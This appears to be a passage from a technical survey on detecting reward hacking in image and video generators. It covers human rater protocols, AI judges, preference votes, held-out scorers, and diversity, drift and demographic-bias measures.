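The team should check whether recognizing a model's look changes raters' picks. Recognition alone is fine, since the test is supposed to measure a visible difference. After the main trials, the team can show raters a few examples from two models, labelled only X and Y, and ask them to sort new images by model. If raters do well, the team should compare each model's hacking rate in the first ten trials with its rate in the last ten. A clear rise suggests that raters learned a look and began to rely on it, though tiredness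 could also contribute. Shorter sessions would then be safer.

The order of the images can also reveal which model made them. In the set that produced the 46 disagreements, Labeller 1 saw the images grouped by prompt and model, while Labeller 2 saw them in random order. Labeller 1 judged the trained model more harshly, if anything, so Bhatnagar found no sign that the grouping had favoured it, but using random order for both labellers would have avoided the question.

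### Authors, experts and crowd workers

Authors can rate images in a pilot, but the main study needs raters with no stake in the result. Experts such as photographers and retouchers probably notice weaker smoothing and fainter edge lines than most people do. Their ratings are useful for catching damage early, but can exaggerate how much it would bother ordinary users. Crowd workers are more like ordinary users, and a team can recruit hundreds of them, but some will rush.

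Guimarães and Perona (2026), in *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Progressive Seed Pruning*, show that crowd workers can give repeatable answers to a simple question. They used Prolific, a site for paid online studies, to recruit 249 people with experience evaluating AI. Each person judged about 100 images in roughly 25 minutes, and three people judged each image. The answer buttons appeared after a short delay to discourage rushing, and sessions expired after 50 minutes.

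All three raters agreed on whether the image matched the prompt for 80.3% of the images. That figure isn't directly comparable with the two-person percentages above, because three people have more chances to disagree. For each remaining image, one of the three pairs of raters still agreed, so pairwise agreement was about 87%. Roughly two-thirds of the answers were "yes", which would put kappa at about 0.7. The scores were also close to those from an earlier study with the same instructions: 53.1% compared with 56.6% for one generator, and 78.7% compared with 77.0% for another.

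Guimarães and Perona also asked each rater about image quality but didn't use the answers in their scores. They included the question so that raters could report an ugly picture there instead of marking it down for prompt match. An over-processing study could likewise let raters report a malformed hand separately.

None of these studies gave the same images to crowd workers and experts, so they can't show how much the choice of rater matters. A sensible plan is to use crowd workers for the main rate and ask a few experts to judge a random fifth of the prompts. If the experts pick a model's images far more often than the crowd does, the damage may be real but hard for most people to see.

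### Screening, screens and fatigue

Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, offer a tested procedure for finding raters who can spot altered images. They studied photographs that attackers had changed to make an image classifier give the wrong label, supposedly without people noticing. Participants rated 50 untouched and 50 altered photographs from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). Before and during the task they had to pass three checks:

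1. **Colour vision.** Participants looked at five patterns of coloured dots and named the digit in each, or said that there was none. One mistake disqualified them.
2. **Comprehension.** They saw six pairs, each with one untouched photograph and one that the researchers had edited by hand, and had to identify the edited one. Two mistakes disqualified them.
3. **Attention.** Six extra images appeared among the other 100. Three were so badly corrupted that anyone should call them modified, and three contained a written instruction to choose a particular answer. Two failures disqualified the participant.

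In the first of six experiments, the researchers invited 128 people. Seventeen failed the colour test, 16 failed the comprehension test and five failed the attention checks. Another 16 left or had technical problems, so 74 remained. Across all six experiments, 346 of the 599 people invited completed the study and passed. At that rate, a team that needs 20 raters should expect to invite about 35. Everyone had said beforehand that they weren't colour-blind. Many of those who failed the colour test had missed the option for seeing no digit, which suggests that at least some of them were careless.

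All three checks would work for the over-processing test with small changes. The comprehension pairs could use saturation and smoothing, and the attention checks could include one absurdly processed image beside two normal ones. Fazlija and colleagues also suggest excluding people who average 2.5 seconds or less per image, or who give the same answer 11 times in a row. A team should never exclude raters just for disagreeing with the majority, because that would raise the agreement figure without improving anyone's judgment.

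Their results also show why a study needs untouched controls. In four experiments, the untouched photographs' ratings averaged between 0.92 and 1.03. In the other two, where the altered photographs were harder to identify on average, they averaged 0.59 and 0.72. The untouched photographs came from the same collection in all six experiments, so people seem to have become more suspicious of normal pictures when the alterations were subtle. In the over-processing test, the same suspicion could increase the "yes" answers to the follow-up question. A few trials with three untouched base-model images would measure how often raters call a normal picture over-processed.

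Fazlija and colleagues allowed only desktop computers, but screen resolution still varied. Researchers running an online study also can't control brightness or night modes, which tint everything orange. Comparing images side by side reduces the problem because every candidate appears on the same screen. But a screen that shows all strong reds at full intensity may still make two different reds look identical, and a small screen hides lost texture. The control pairs help because each rater judges them on the same screen as the main trials. A team can also ask raters to turn off night mode.

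Fatigue is harder to judge, since neither crowd study measured its effect. Fazlija and colleagues put all six attention checks in the first three-quarters of the task so that tired people wouldn't fail them. This is fair to participants, because failing meant losing part of their pay, but it leaves the last quarter unchecked. An over-processing study could keep its exclusion checks early and spread control pairs throughout. If raters identify 30% extra saturation in 94% of pairs at the start and 80% at the end, the session is too long. The example protocol has 50 trials of three full-size images, or 150 images, more than in either crowd study.

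### AI models as raters

A vision-language model can judge thousands of images overnight. Fazlija and colleagues would have paid about $4.90 for GPT-4o to rate all 2,966 altered versions that one attack could produce, compared with roughly £215 for a human study. How good the model's ratings are depends on how the images are damaged.

Ba and colleagues used an AI judge to look for reward hacking every 100 training steps. They gave it a normal image, examples of the damage that each of four reward models causes, and a short description of each kind of damage. The description for the reward model HPS mentions oversaturation, distorted sharpness and vertical stripes. At step 200 the judge reported such damage, so the program dropped HPS and returned to an earlier checkpoint. In a test on one prompt, human experts also identified hacking caused by HPS from step 200.

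GPT-4o agreed with human experts on 90.5% of 200 samples, Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking on 87.5% and GLM-4.5V on 84.0%. At this sample size, the 95% intervals are about 86% to 94% for GPT-4o and 78% to 88% for GLM-4.5V.

These percentages are hard to interpret because the paper doesn't report how many of the 200 samples the experts considered hacked. Here are two invented samples that both give 90.5%:

| | 100 of 200 hacked | 20 of 200 hacked |
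|---|---|---|
| Hacked images the judge caught | 90 | 10 |
| Hacked images it missed | 10 | 10 |
| Clean images it flagged | 9 | 9 |
| Agreement with experts | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| Kappa | 0.81 | 0.46 |

The judge catches 90% of the hacked images in the first sample but only half in the second, where nearly half of its warnings are false. A program that called every image clean would label 90% of the second sample correctly. Anyone reporting agreement with experts should therefore give the counts of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives.

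The paper also doesn't say how many experts there were or how often they agreed. If two experts agree on only 88% of images, an AI judge at 90.5% is doing about as well as anyone could expect, but if they agree on 99%, the judge is making many mistakes that a person wouldn't. The source of the samples also matters, because a judge that has seen damage from four reward models may recognise damage from those four and still miss the damage a fifth causes.

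Agreement can even rise because people and AI models make the same mistake. If 30 of 200 images have slightly waxy skin that both the experts and the judge miss, all 30 count as agreements. This could easily happen with reward hacking, because reward models learn from human votes and may overrate vivid colour, as people do. Control images expose such errors because the team knows which pictures it smoothed.

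AI models can share errors too. In Bhatnagar's study, one vision-language model picked the best of 16 base-model images for each prompt, and another judged whether the picks were correct. The judge accepted 34.7% of the picks that people considered wrong, but only 18.8% of the wrong images from the trained model. The wrong picks had faults that the first model had missed, and the judge tended to miss them too. The picks scored 5.5 points below the trained model's images when people judged them, but 0.5 points above when the AI judge did. Two other AI judges accepted the wrong picks in the same way, so a panel of similar models would not have fixed the problem.

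Reward training similarly favours images whose faults the reward model misses, so a judge that resembles the reward model is a poor choice for detecting hacking. But a different kind of judge can overstate the gap. An object detector much like the trained model's reward put the picks 10.8 points behind, about twice the gap that people saw.

GPT-4o seems to be particularly bad at detecting subtle sharpening. In *SCOOTER*, it correctly rated 89% to 95% of the altered photographs as modified for four of the six attacks, but only 61% for the fifth and 29% for the sixth, which slightly sharpens edges and deforms the background. People rated the sixth attack's images −0.52 on average, on the "modified" side of the scale, while GPT-4o's average was +0.50. GPT-4o is an old model now and newer ones may do better, but a team would have to test them on the kind of damage it is looking for.

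Newer AI judges can still disagree with each other. Ban and colleagues trained the generator Ideogram-4 with an existing combination of rewards and asked two AI models to compare the result with the base model. Gemini 3.5 Flash preferred the trained model in 40.1% of comparisons and GPT-5.4 in 57.9%, so training appeared to help only when GPT-5.4 was the judge. Both were judging overall preference, which depends more on taste than judging visible damage does.

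An AI judge should take the same tests as a human rater: images with saturation and smoothing increased in known steps, untouched images, and repeated trials with the candidates in a new order. It also needs the images at full size, because many systems shrink them first. If it passes, a team can use it to screen images from every checkpoint and decide which checkpoints to show to people. The team should still calculate the hacking rate from human picks and report the AI judge's rate beside it.

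## Reading the hacking rate beside preference votes and automatic scores

A rater can pick an image as the most over-processed and still like it best, even if it shows a sunset too orange to be real. A reward-optimised model may also draw better hands or follow the prompt more closely, which can outweigh slightly waxy skin. The hacking rate measures only how processed the images look, so a team also needs preference votes on which image is better overall.

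Whether stronger colour improves a generator's pictures depends partly on how they looked before training with the reward. *Follow-Your-Preference* (2025) studied inpainting, where a generator fills in a missing part of a picture. HPSv2 favoured bright lighting, vivid colours and rich detail in this task too. But when HPSv2 was the reward for FLUX.1 Fill, a generator whose own pictures are plain, the paper describes the results as visually pleasing.

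### Four combinations

Suppose a team shows raters pairs of images, one from a reward-optimised model and one from its base model. The hacking rate is high if raters pick the reward-optimised model's image as the more over-processed one clearly more than half the time. A different group of raters then votes on which image in each pair is better.

| | Trained model wins the preference votes | Trained model loses the preference votes |
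|---|---|---|
| **High hacking rate** | People notice the processing but like it, or other improvements outweigh it | Reward hacking is likely if the reward score rose |
| **Low hacking rate** | Training probably improved the pictures | Something other than processing got worse |

A model with a high hacking rate that wins the votes doesn't meet the definition of reward hacking, because people got pictures they prefer. It may still have a fault worth fixing. To find out, the team can match the two groups' answers prompt by prompt. Here is an invented result for 200 prompts:

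| Image that most raters called over-processed | Prompts | Trained model won the vote | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model's | 120 | 60 | 50% |
| Base model's | 80 | 64 | 80% |
| All prompts | 200 | 124 | 62% |

The trained model wins overall but only ties on the 120 prompts where its images look more processed. Milder processing might therefore win it more votes. The table can't prove this, because the model may also have done badly in other ways on those prompts.

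A generator can have a low hacking rate and still lose preference votes because the content of its images has changed. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) reports that a generator began adding people the prompt hadn't mentioned, because its reward model gave higher scores to images with people. The generator also drifted towards an anime style when the prompt didn't ask for a photograph. If a prompt asks for an empty beach and the image includes a person, few raters would pick it as over-processed, because an added person doesn't look like heavy editing, but many would vote against it.

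Even the best combination, a low hacking rate and a win in the preference votes, leaves some things unchecked, such as whether the model's images have become too similar to each other. If either result is within its margin of error, the team can't place the model in the table.

### Voters who preferred the base model

Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale*, collected about 9,600 preference votes on generated videos to test DDRL, a method that trains the generator to raise the reward while also training it on a fixed set of good examples. Flow-GRPO's penalty instead compares the generator with the base model on the generator's current outputs. Ye and colleagues argue that this penalty becomes unreliable when those outputs are unlike anything in the base model's training data.

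They trained Nvidia's Cosmos2.5 video generator with DDRL, DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO. Fifteen researchers saw pairs of videos made from the same prompt, in random order and without the models' names, and chose the better one or declared a tie. After 256 training steps, DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO had both raised the reward, but the voters preferred the base model's videos. DDRL also raised the reward, and the voters preferred its videos to the base model's.

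Of the two losing methods, DanceGRPO produced videos with exaggerated colour and style, so it would probably have had a high hacking rate as well. Flow-GRPO's videos were blurry and jittery. Jitter isn't a sign of heavy editing, so a question about over-processing might have made Flow-GRPO look better than the votes did.

For most of the votes, Ye and colleagues stopped training at 128 steps to limit the damage. One of their two rewards, VideoAlign, is the average of three scores. These are the results for the smaller generator when it made videos from text:

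| Model | Text alignment | Motion quality | Visual quality | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.69 | −0.45 | −0.01 | 0.41 |
| DanceGRPO | 1.50 | 0.16 | 0.49 | 0.72 |
| Flow-GRPO | 1.67 | −0.43 | −0.02 | 0.41 |
| DDRL | 1.76 | −0.19 | 0.24 | 0.60 |

DanceGRPO has the highest average score, but its videos match their prompts less well than the base model's. Ye and colleagues treat this trade-off as a sign of reward hacking. But checking the separate scores helps only when the damage lowers one of them. DanceGRPO also has the highest visual-quality score, so the problem with its colours did not show up there.

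### Legible text, less popular pictures

Ye and colleagues also trained the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to write legible text. They chose checkpoints with similar text accuracy and collected more votes. The vote difference below is the share of comparisons a model won against DDRL minus the share it lost.

| Model | Text accuracy | Vote difference against DDRL | PickScore | ImageReward |
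|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.566 | not reported | 0.865 | 1.13 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.846 | −53.0 points | 0.837 | 0.80 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.845 | −22.1 points | 0.855 | 1.03 |
| DDRL | 0.823 | 0 | 0.865 | 1.14 |

If each tie counts as half a win, DanceGRPO won about 24% of its comparisons with DDRL, and Flow-GRPO won about 39%. Both had slightly higher text accuracy than DDRL, so the reward alone would have ranked DDRL last, even though raters preferred it to both. The GDRO user study, which also used a text reward, found a similar mismatch between reward and perceived quality.

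DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO tended to simplify the scene and put a large caption in the middle. Voters could reasonably dislike that, but a rater would call it over-processed only if the background looked wiped, so these models might have had ordinary hacking rates.

### How far the votes can be trusted

The paper explains its vote difference with an example in which DDRL wins 40% of comparisons and loses 18%, but it gives the difference as 32 points instead of 22. The error is only in an illustration, so it doesn't mean the results are wrong. But for the text images, the paper reports only the difference, without the wins, losses and ties that readers would need to check it. A difference of 22 points could mean 40% against 18% with 42% ties, or 61% against 39% with none.

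A more serious limit is that most votes compare some model with DDRL. The direct votes against the base model come from the 256-step video test. Elsewhere, a reader has to infer how DanceGRPO compares with the base model from how badly each lost to DDRL, and that can go wrong. Suppose voters rank three models on ten prompts:

- On six prompts, they put DDRL first, the base model second and model M last.
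- On the other four, they put M first, DDRL second and the base model last.

The base model beats M on six of the ten prompts, even though M does much better against DDRL. M loses to DDRL on only six prompts, while the base model loses on all ten.

For the 128-step videos, DanceGRPO lost to DDRL by less than the base model did in seven of the eight settings. Taken at face value, that suggests DanceGRPO had improved on the base model at that point, and that the damage outweighed the gains only later. Direct votes between DanceGRPO and the base model at 128 steps would have settled this. For the text images, the paper reports no votes for the base model, so the votes can't show that either rival method made the pictures worse than before training.

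The voters weren't typical users either. All fifteen were researchers, and about half had co-written the paper and could have recognised DanceGRPO's images by their strong colours without seeing its name. The votes were also split among 24 results, three comparisons in each of eight settings, which leaves about 400 votes per result if the team spread them evenly. The margin of error on a vote difference could then be nearly 10 points, even if every vote were independent.

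### Scorers kept out of training

Votes are expensive, so many studies instead use held-out evaluators, which are scorers not used in training. Training can teach a generator to exploit the errors of its reward model, but it doesn't directly reward exploiting the errors of a held-out evaluator. If the reward rises while held-out scores fall, the generator may be hacking the reward.

Let $h$ be the held-out evaluator's score and $r^*$ people's judgment, on a common scale. The change in the average held-out score after training is

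$$\Delta h = \Delta r^* + \Delta(h - r^*).$$

The last term is the change in the evaluator's error. Suppose the pictures get worse by 1 point but the evaluator overrates their new look by 1.5 points. Its score rises by 0.5, and the damage goes unnoticed. An evaluator can also underrate a real improvement and give a false alarm. Held-out scores are therefore most useful when the evaluator's errors are mostly unrelated to the reward's errors.

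That seems to have been true for the text images. The reward was text accuracy, and PickScore and ImageReward both ranked the three trained models in the same order as the voters did. In a similar case, He and colleagues trained a generator to put the right objects in its pictures. They took falling scores on PickScore, HPSv3 and an aesthetic measure as a sign of reward hacking.

The results are harder to interpret when the reward is itself a preference model. Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2 and used PickScore and ImageReward as held-out evaluators. With a training method called AlignProp, the scores on one set of prompts changed as follows:

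| Scorer | Base model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 23.57 | 24.93 |
| PickScore | 20.55 | 20.21 |
| ImageReward | −0.069 | 0.032 |

Kim and Sim describe results like this as mild reward hacking, but only PickScore supports that reading. Someone who had used only ImageReward would have reported an improvement. Kim and Sim acknowledge that such evaluators are useful only if one scorer's strengths make up for another's weaknesses.

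Passaro and colleagues sensibly count a measure's result as neither a win nor a loss when the measure relies on the same image-reading network as the reward, or a closely related one. HPSv2.1, for example, is plainly too close to HPSv2 to serve as an independent check on a model trained on HPSv2, even though the names differ.

### Faults that come from the votes

Two scorers can share a fault even if neither team copied the other's program. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) tested this by changing one of 40 attributes at a time in face photographs and recording how each scorer responded to the 16,000 edited images. Facial attractiveness was the attribute most strongly linked to the score for four preference models (PickScore, MPS, HPSv2.1 and HPSv3). CLIP and an aesthetic predictor, which weren't trained on preference votes, didn't show this pattern.

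Many of the preference models started from CLIP, so the bias probably came from the votes rather than the network. ImageReward was less affected, which the paper suggests may be because its annotation instructions put the least weight on personal taste. If a generator trained on PickScore made every portrait more glamorous, HPSv3 would probably give the portraits higher scores too, even if users had asked for an ordinary face. If the portraits also had smoother skin, none of the four scorers could be relied on to detect waxiness.

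Combining scorers removes some biases but not shared ones. *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026) got its best inpainting results by averaging the choices of several reward models. This makes sense for colour, because in that task HPSv2 tended to favour vivid pictures and PickScore muted ones. But an average of four scorers that all favour attractive faces would still favour them. The PickScore colour result differs from Mao and colleagues' report that PickScore favours oversaturation, so a team should test its scorers on its own kind of images.

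A defence against reward hacking can make a scorer worse as an evaluator. Ban and colleagues randomly changed the brightness, contrast and saturation of images while training their reward model on Arena votes. This should make it harder for a generator to raise its score by boosting colour. It could also make the reward model less sensitive to oversaturation, though they trained it as a reward and didn't test how well it detects oversaturation.

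### Reward models that mark down detail

A shared fault can also affect how scorers rate smooth or empty pictures. In *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a language model to add details of style and setting to 800 short prompts, then made images from both versions with six generators. With every generator, the images from the expanded prompts scored lower on average on CLIP, ImageReward, HPS and PickScore. Of the existing scorers they tested, only the aesthetic score, which ignores the prompt, went up with every generator.

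| Scorer | Stable Diffusion 1.5, short prompt | Expanded prompt | FLUX.1-dev, short prompt | Expanded prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.336 | 0.309 | 0.333 | 0.326 |
| ImageReward | 0.188 | −0.078 | 0.982 | 0.967 |
| HPS | 0.267 | 0.264 | 0.279 | 0.278 |
| PickScore | 20.689 | 20.395 | 22.021 | 21.899 |
| Aesthetic score | 5.884 | 6.169 | 6.642 | 6.846 |

Ba's team explain the drop with an approximate formula for the CLIP score of image $v$ and text $t$:

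$$\text{CLIP}(v,t) \approx \frac{I(v;t)}{\sqrt{I(t)\, I(v)}}.$$

Here $I(t)$ and $I(v)$ are the amounts of information in the text and the image, and $I(v;t)$ is the amount they share. Suppose a prompt contains 4 units of information and an image shows all of it and nothing else. The score is $4/\sqrt{4 \times 4} = 1$. If the image also contains 5 units that aren't in the prompt, such as the weave of a coat and a street behind it, the score drops to $4/\sqrt{4 \times 9}$, or about 0.67, even though the image still shows everything in the prompt. CLIP doesn't calculate these quantities, but the formula shows why a score for matching text could favour plain pictures.

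If this account is right, a generator can raise its score by removing texture or background, and a held-out evaluator with the same bias will also score the result highly. That evaluator could also give a lower score to a model that has learned to draw more detail. The hacking rate would be a useful check in both cases, since raters can see whether a surface looks stripped of texture or just simple.

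The evidence for the fault is weaker than the paper suggests. Some of the drops in score are tiny, especially with FLUX.1-dev. More importantly, Ba's team assumed the richer images were better without asking people to vote on them. One of their expanded prompts includes "Cinematic post-processing", which is close to a request for an over-processed picture, so some of the lower scores may have been deserved.

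The same assumption affects their accuracy figures. HPS's 72.88% agreement with human choices is an average over three types of image pairs, but people voted on only one type. In the other two, the richer image counted as the right answer by definition.

| Scorer | Average over all pairs | Pairs that people voted on | Richer image against the voters' favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 60.30% | 64.29% | 52.80% |
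| HPS | 72.88% | 66.98% | 71.63% |
| PickScore | 79.04% | 74.80% | 75.37% |
| ICT | 87.58% | 64.65% | 100% |
| HP | 88.47% | 64.97% | 100% |

The team's own scorers are ICT, which measures how fully an image shows what the prompt describes without penalizing extra detail, and HP, which scores the image alone. They have the best averages, but PickScore and HPS both did better on the pairs people judged. PickScore also gave the richer image the higher score about three-quarters of the time. That doesn't contradict the first experiment, because these richer images came from a newer generator than many of the images they were compared with.

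The team did collect votes when they compared trained generators, and the results show that held-out evaluators can give higher scores to a model that people like less. They trained one copy of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo on PickScore and another on ICT and HP combined. The copy trained on PickScore had the higher ImageReward score (1.106 against 1.011) and aesthetic score (6.924 against 6.558), and neither scorer had been part of its training. Yet ten annotators who compared the two copies on a separate set of 300 prompts preferred the copy trained on ICT and HP 71.4% of the time. Ba's team say that PickScore training had distorted colour and style.

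### Counting images that improve on every score

An average score can rise because a few images improve a lot while most get worse. Ba and colleagues (2026) therefore count images one at a time. They use $K$ scorers to score each image from the trained model and the base model's image for the same prompt. One image dominates the other if none of its scores is lower and at least one is higher.

- The joint domination rate, $\text{JDR}_K$, is the share of images on which the trained model dominates the base model.
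- The joint collapse rate, $\text{JCR}_K$, is the share on which the base model dominates the trained model.

This invented example shows how much each score changed after training, for five prompts:

| Prompt | Training reward | Held-out scorer X | Held-out scorer Y | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old fisherman | +3 | +1 | +4 | Trained model dominates |
| Forest path | +4 | −1 | +1 | Neither |
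| Market stall | +5 | −2 | −1 | Neither |
| Boat on a lake | +2 | +4 | −1 | Neither |
| Frosty window | −1 | −1 | −2 | Base model dominates |
| Average | +2.6 | +0.2 | +0.2 | |

All three average scores went up, but only 20% of images improved on every score (the joint domination rate). The joint collapse rate is also 20%.

The market stall looks most like reward hacking, since the reward rose sharply and both held-out scores fell. It doesn't count as a collapse, though, because the reward is one of the three scores. If the team leaves the reward out, the market stall does count, and the joint collapse rate rises from 20% to 40%. A collapse rate that includes the training reward will miss the images in which the generator exploited that reward.

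Ba and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo on HPS alone and compared it with the base model on four scorers: HPS, CLIP, ICT and HP. The trained model had the higher HPS score on 88.30% of images, but improved on all four scorers for only 8.03%. If the four results had been unrelated, their separate win rates would have given about 6.8%. The joint collapse rate was 3.06%, and could not have exceeded 11.7% because the HPS score rose on all the other images.

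The team's own method did better, with 17.10% joint domination and 2.39% joint collapse on the four scorers. It also reached 47.98% joint domination on ICT and HP alone, but it trained on those two rewards until the end of training, so they aren't held-out evaluators.

Both rates ignore how much a score changed, so a gain of 0.001 counts as much as a large one. They also depend on the number of scorers, because each extra scorer makes it harder to win on all of them. Rates from studies that use different sets of scorers aren't comparable.

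The rates also don't closely follow human votes. Ten annotators compared the team's method with several others. A model trained on a weighted mix of all four rewards lost to it 79.57% of the time, and the HPS-only model lost 74.19%. The mixed model had the better joint domination rate, 13.42% against 8.03%, but it did no better in the votes. The gap between the two vote results is probably too small to mean much. The annotators saw 300 prompts, but all the published win rates match whole numbers of wins out of 93, which suggests that each comparison used fewer than 300 votes.

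### Warning signs during training

Some signals take little enough compute to check at every checkpoint. Ye and colleagues suggest tracking the generator's error on its original task of removing noise from ordinary examples. In their experience, if that error rises by more than 10%, most of the generator's outputs show hacking. They also mention a steep rise in the reward or a sharp fall in its spread as possible signs.

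Kim and Sim propose testing how fragile the reward is by making a tiny change to an image, chosen to lower its score as much as possible, and recording the drop. In their HPSv2 training run, bigger drops correlated with lower PickScore (−0.80) and lower ImageReward (−0.67). Both comparisons use other preference models instead of people, so this signal could share those models' faults.

Ba and colleagues' 2026 results are less encouraging about simple statistics. For the prompt on which experts saw HPS damage from step 200, the team scored 50 images at each stage of training. Neither the average scores nor their spread changed clearly at step 200. The average HPS score fell from 0.256 at step 100 to 0.224 at step 500, so watching for a rise would have missed the problem. A measure of the shift in the scores' distribution did jump at step 200, but it jumped for all four rewards, so it couldn't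 identify HPS as the cause. By step 300, the measure for HPS was back below its step-100 level.

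## What a low hacking rate can miss

If a generator adds a stranger to an empty beach without being asked, few raters will pick the image as over-processed, because the addition doesn't look like heavy editing. The hacking rate can also stay low when a generator changes which people it draws or when its images become less varied.

### Content nobody asked for

The run in *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* that produced unrequested people and an anime style seemed to be going well at first, because the reward and the held-out PickScore rose together. Later, PickScore stalled or fell. The published examples come from step 780, and the paper doesn't report how often each change occurred. It does report that the reward model tended to score attractive images with small mismatches to the prompt higher than plainer images that followed it exactly.

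*AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) describes a similar bias in standard reward models, which often put too much weight on bright lighting, high contrast, sharp detail and compositions centred on people. Images optimised for HPSv3 scored well but got details of the prompt wrong. Raters might see the contrast and sharpness as over-processing but miss the change of subject.

*E-GRPO* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares six ways of training FLUX.1-dev with HPS as the only reward. It holds out the CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its prompt.

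| Training method | HPS | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.311 | 0.388 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.353 | 0.375 |
| BranchGRPO | 0.358 | 0.365 |
| MixGRPO | 0.378 | 0.358 |
| TempFlowGRPO | 0.382 | 0.357 |
| GranularGRPO | 0.385 | 0.355 |
| E-GRPO | 0.391 | 0.355 |

The methods that raised HPS most generally had the lowest CLIP scores. Some of the drop may be harmless, since CLIP scores can also fall when an image has extra detail. But the paper's sample images include a clear failure. Given the prompt "A papaya fruit dressed as a sailor", the DanceGRPO model drew a person holding a papaya. Using HPS and CLIP together as the reward raised E-GRPO's CLIP score to 0.401, but CLIP was no longer an independent check because the model was trained on it.

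To find such changes, evaluators can break each prompt into short statements before generating any images, such as "the papaya is wearing a sailor's hat", and have raters mark each one true or false. Han and colleagues used a simpler method for prompts that request lettering, judging text accuracy and visual quality separately.

Checking images against statements taken from the prompt won't catch additions, such as the stranger on the beach, because no statement covers them. Raters also need to answer "Does the image show anything important that the description doesn't ask for or imply?" for both the base model's images and the trained model's. If the base model adds people to 6 of 100 scenes that don't call for them and the trained model adds people to 31, training has changed the content. For style, raters can sort the images into photographs, illustrations and other types, and the team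 can compare each type's share between the two models. Deformed objects need their own question, since raters are told to ignore them when judging over-processing.

### Who appears in the pictures

A reward can also change which people a generator draws. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied this by adjusting the random noise that each image starts from, step by step, until the finished image scored higher. They didn't train any generators, so the results show what the reward models favour, and a trained generator could change by more or less.

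The team measured sexualised content by using prompts such as "a photo of a Black female holding a cellphone" and running an automatic classifier on each image before and after optimisation. With PickScore as the reward, the share of images flagged as not safe for work rose by an average of 19 percentage points for female subjects and 7 for male ones. Exposed skin increased 2.3 times as much for female subjects as for male ones.

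Other prompts, such as "a photo of a doctor working at the hospital", did not specify race or gender. The team searched for starting noise that produced a person from a particular group, raised the reward, and classified the person again. Raising the HPS reward turned 89.2% of non-White subjects into people the program classified as White, compared with 76.1% for ImageReward and 36.2% for CLIP. White subjects nearly always stayed White.

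When the team lowered the reward instead, non-White subjects tended to keep their classification, so altering the noise alone doesn't explain the shift. In a separate test, HPS and ImageReward also favoured White subjects, ranking them highest among matched photographs that differed mainly in race or gender, even for prompts with words like "dishonest". However, the classifier relied on CLIP's features and HPS is built on CLIP, so optimisation may have changed those features more than it changed the face a person would see. Human labels on a sample of the images would help to settle this.

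Asking raters which image looks most over-processed can't detect this shift, because a change in the doctor's race doesn't make an image look edited. The pattern appears only across many images, so a rater who sees the base model's Black doctor beside the trained model's White one has no reason to pick either.

The extra test is to make many images from prompts that leave the person's identity open, record the apparent race and gender, and compare each group's share between the two models. With 64 images per prompt, a share of 50% has a margin of error of about 12 points, so the team should combine results over many prompts. It should also publish both models' shares, not just the change, because the base model may already draw nearly all doctors as White men. To test for sexualised content, the team can use prompts that don't call for it and have raters answer yes or no for each image. Results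 for men and women should be reported separately, because a modest average could hide a large effect on one group.

### Sixty-four versions of one picture

The example protocol uses one image per prompt from each model, so a generator that always draws the same elderly fisherman from the same angle can still get a low hacking rate. Passaro and colleagues make the same point about ImageReward and PickScore, which score each image in isolation and so can't detect near-identical outputs.

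To measure variety, a program first converts each image into a list of numbers, called features, so that similar pictures have similar lists. He and colleagues then average the distance between every pair of images made from the same prompt:

$$\text{Div} = \text{mean}_{i \neq j}\left(1 - \frac{e_i \cdot e_j}{|e_i|\,|e_j|}\right).$$

Here $e_i$ is the feature list for image $i$. If all the images are identical, the result is zero.

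Before training, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scored 21.84 on the scale that He and colleagues report. It scored 15.6 after GRPO training to draw the right objects, with no penalty for drift. The trained model's pictures were also noisy, with blurred backgrounds, so raters would probably have noticed something wrong anyway.

A version trained to write legible text is a better example of a hidden loss of diversity. It used the team's selective drift penalty but no reward for variety. Its diversity score fell by about 9%, to 19.89, while PickScore barely moved (22.40 before, 22.41 after) and ImageReward rose, though HPSv3 dropped slightly. Giving extra weight to good images that differed from the rest of their group brought diversity back up to 21.60. But that weighting used the same kind of features as the diversity score, so the recovery is weaker evidence of a real change in diversity than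 the drop was.

An average distance can also hide clusters. Suppose a generator makes eight images, four copies each of two pictures that are 0.5 apart. Of the 28 pairs, 12 have a distance of zero and 16 have a distance of 0.5, so the average is 0.29. Eight different pictures, all 0.29 apart, would get the same score, so a team should look at the images as well as the number.

Passaro and colleagues made 64 images per prompt and measured variety with DreamSim, a network trained to match human judgments of similarity. They also measured drift, meaning how far the whole set of images had moved from the base model's set. Their measure, the Fréchet distance, compares the average and spread of the features. With a single feature it would be

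$$(\mu_{\text{trained}} - \mu_{\text{base}})^2 + (\sigma_{\text{trained}} - \sigma_{\text{base}})^2,$$

where $\mu$ is the average and $\sigma$ the standard deviation. Take brightness as the feature, and suppose the base model's images have an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. A trained model with an average of 6.5 and the same spread has a drift of 2.25. So does one with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of only 0.5. The first model makes brighter pictures, and the second has lost most of its variety.

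Drift and variety therefore need separate numbers. These are results for versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium trained to draw the right objects, all at about the same reward of 0.95:

| Model | Diversity (higher is more varied) | Drift from base model |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, reward 0.63 | 0.302 | none |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.155 | 114 |
| AWM | 0.095 | 159 |
| RAM, stronger drift penalty | 0.184 | 113 |
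| Passaro and colleagues' MMD version | 0.200 | 111 |

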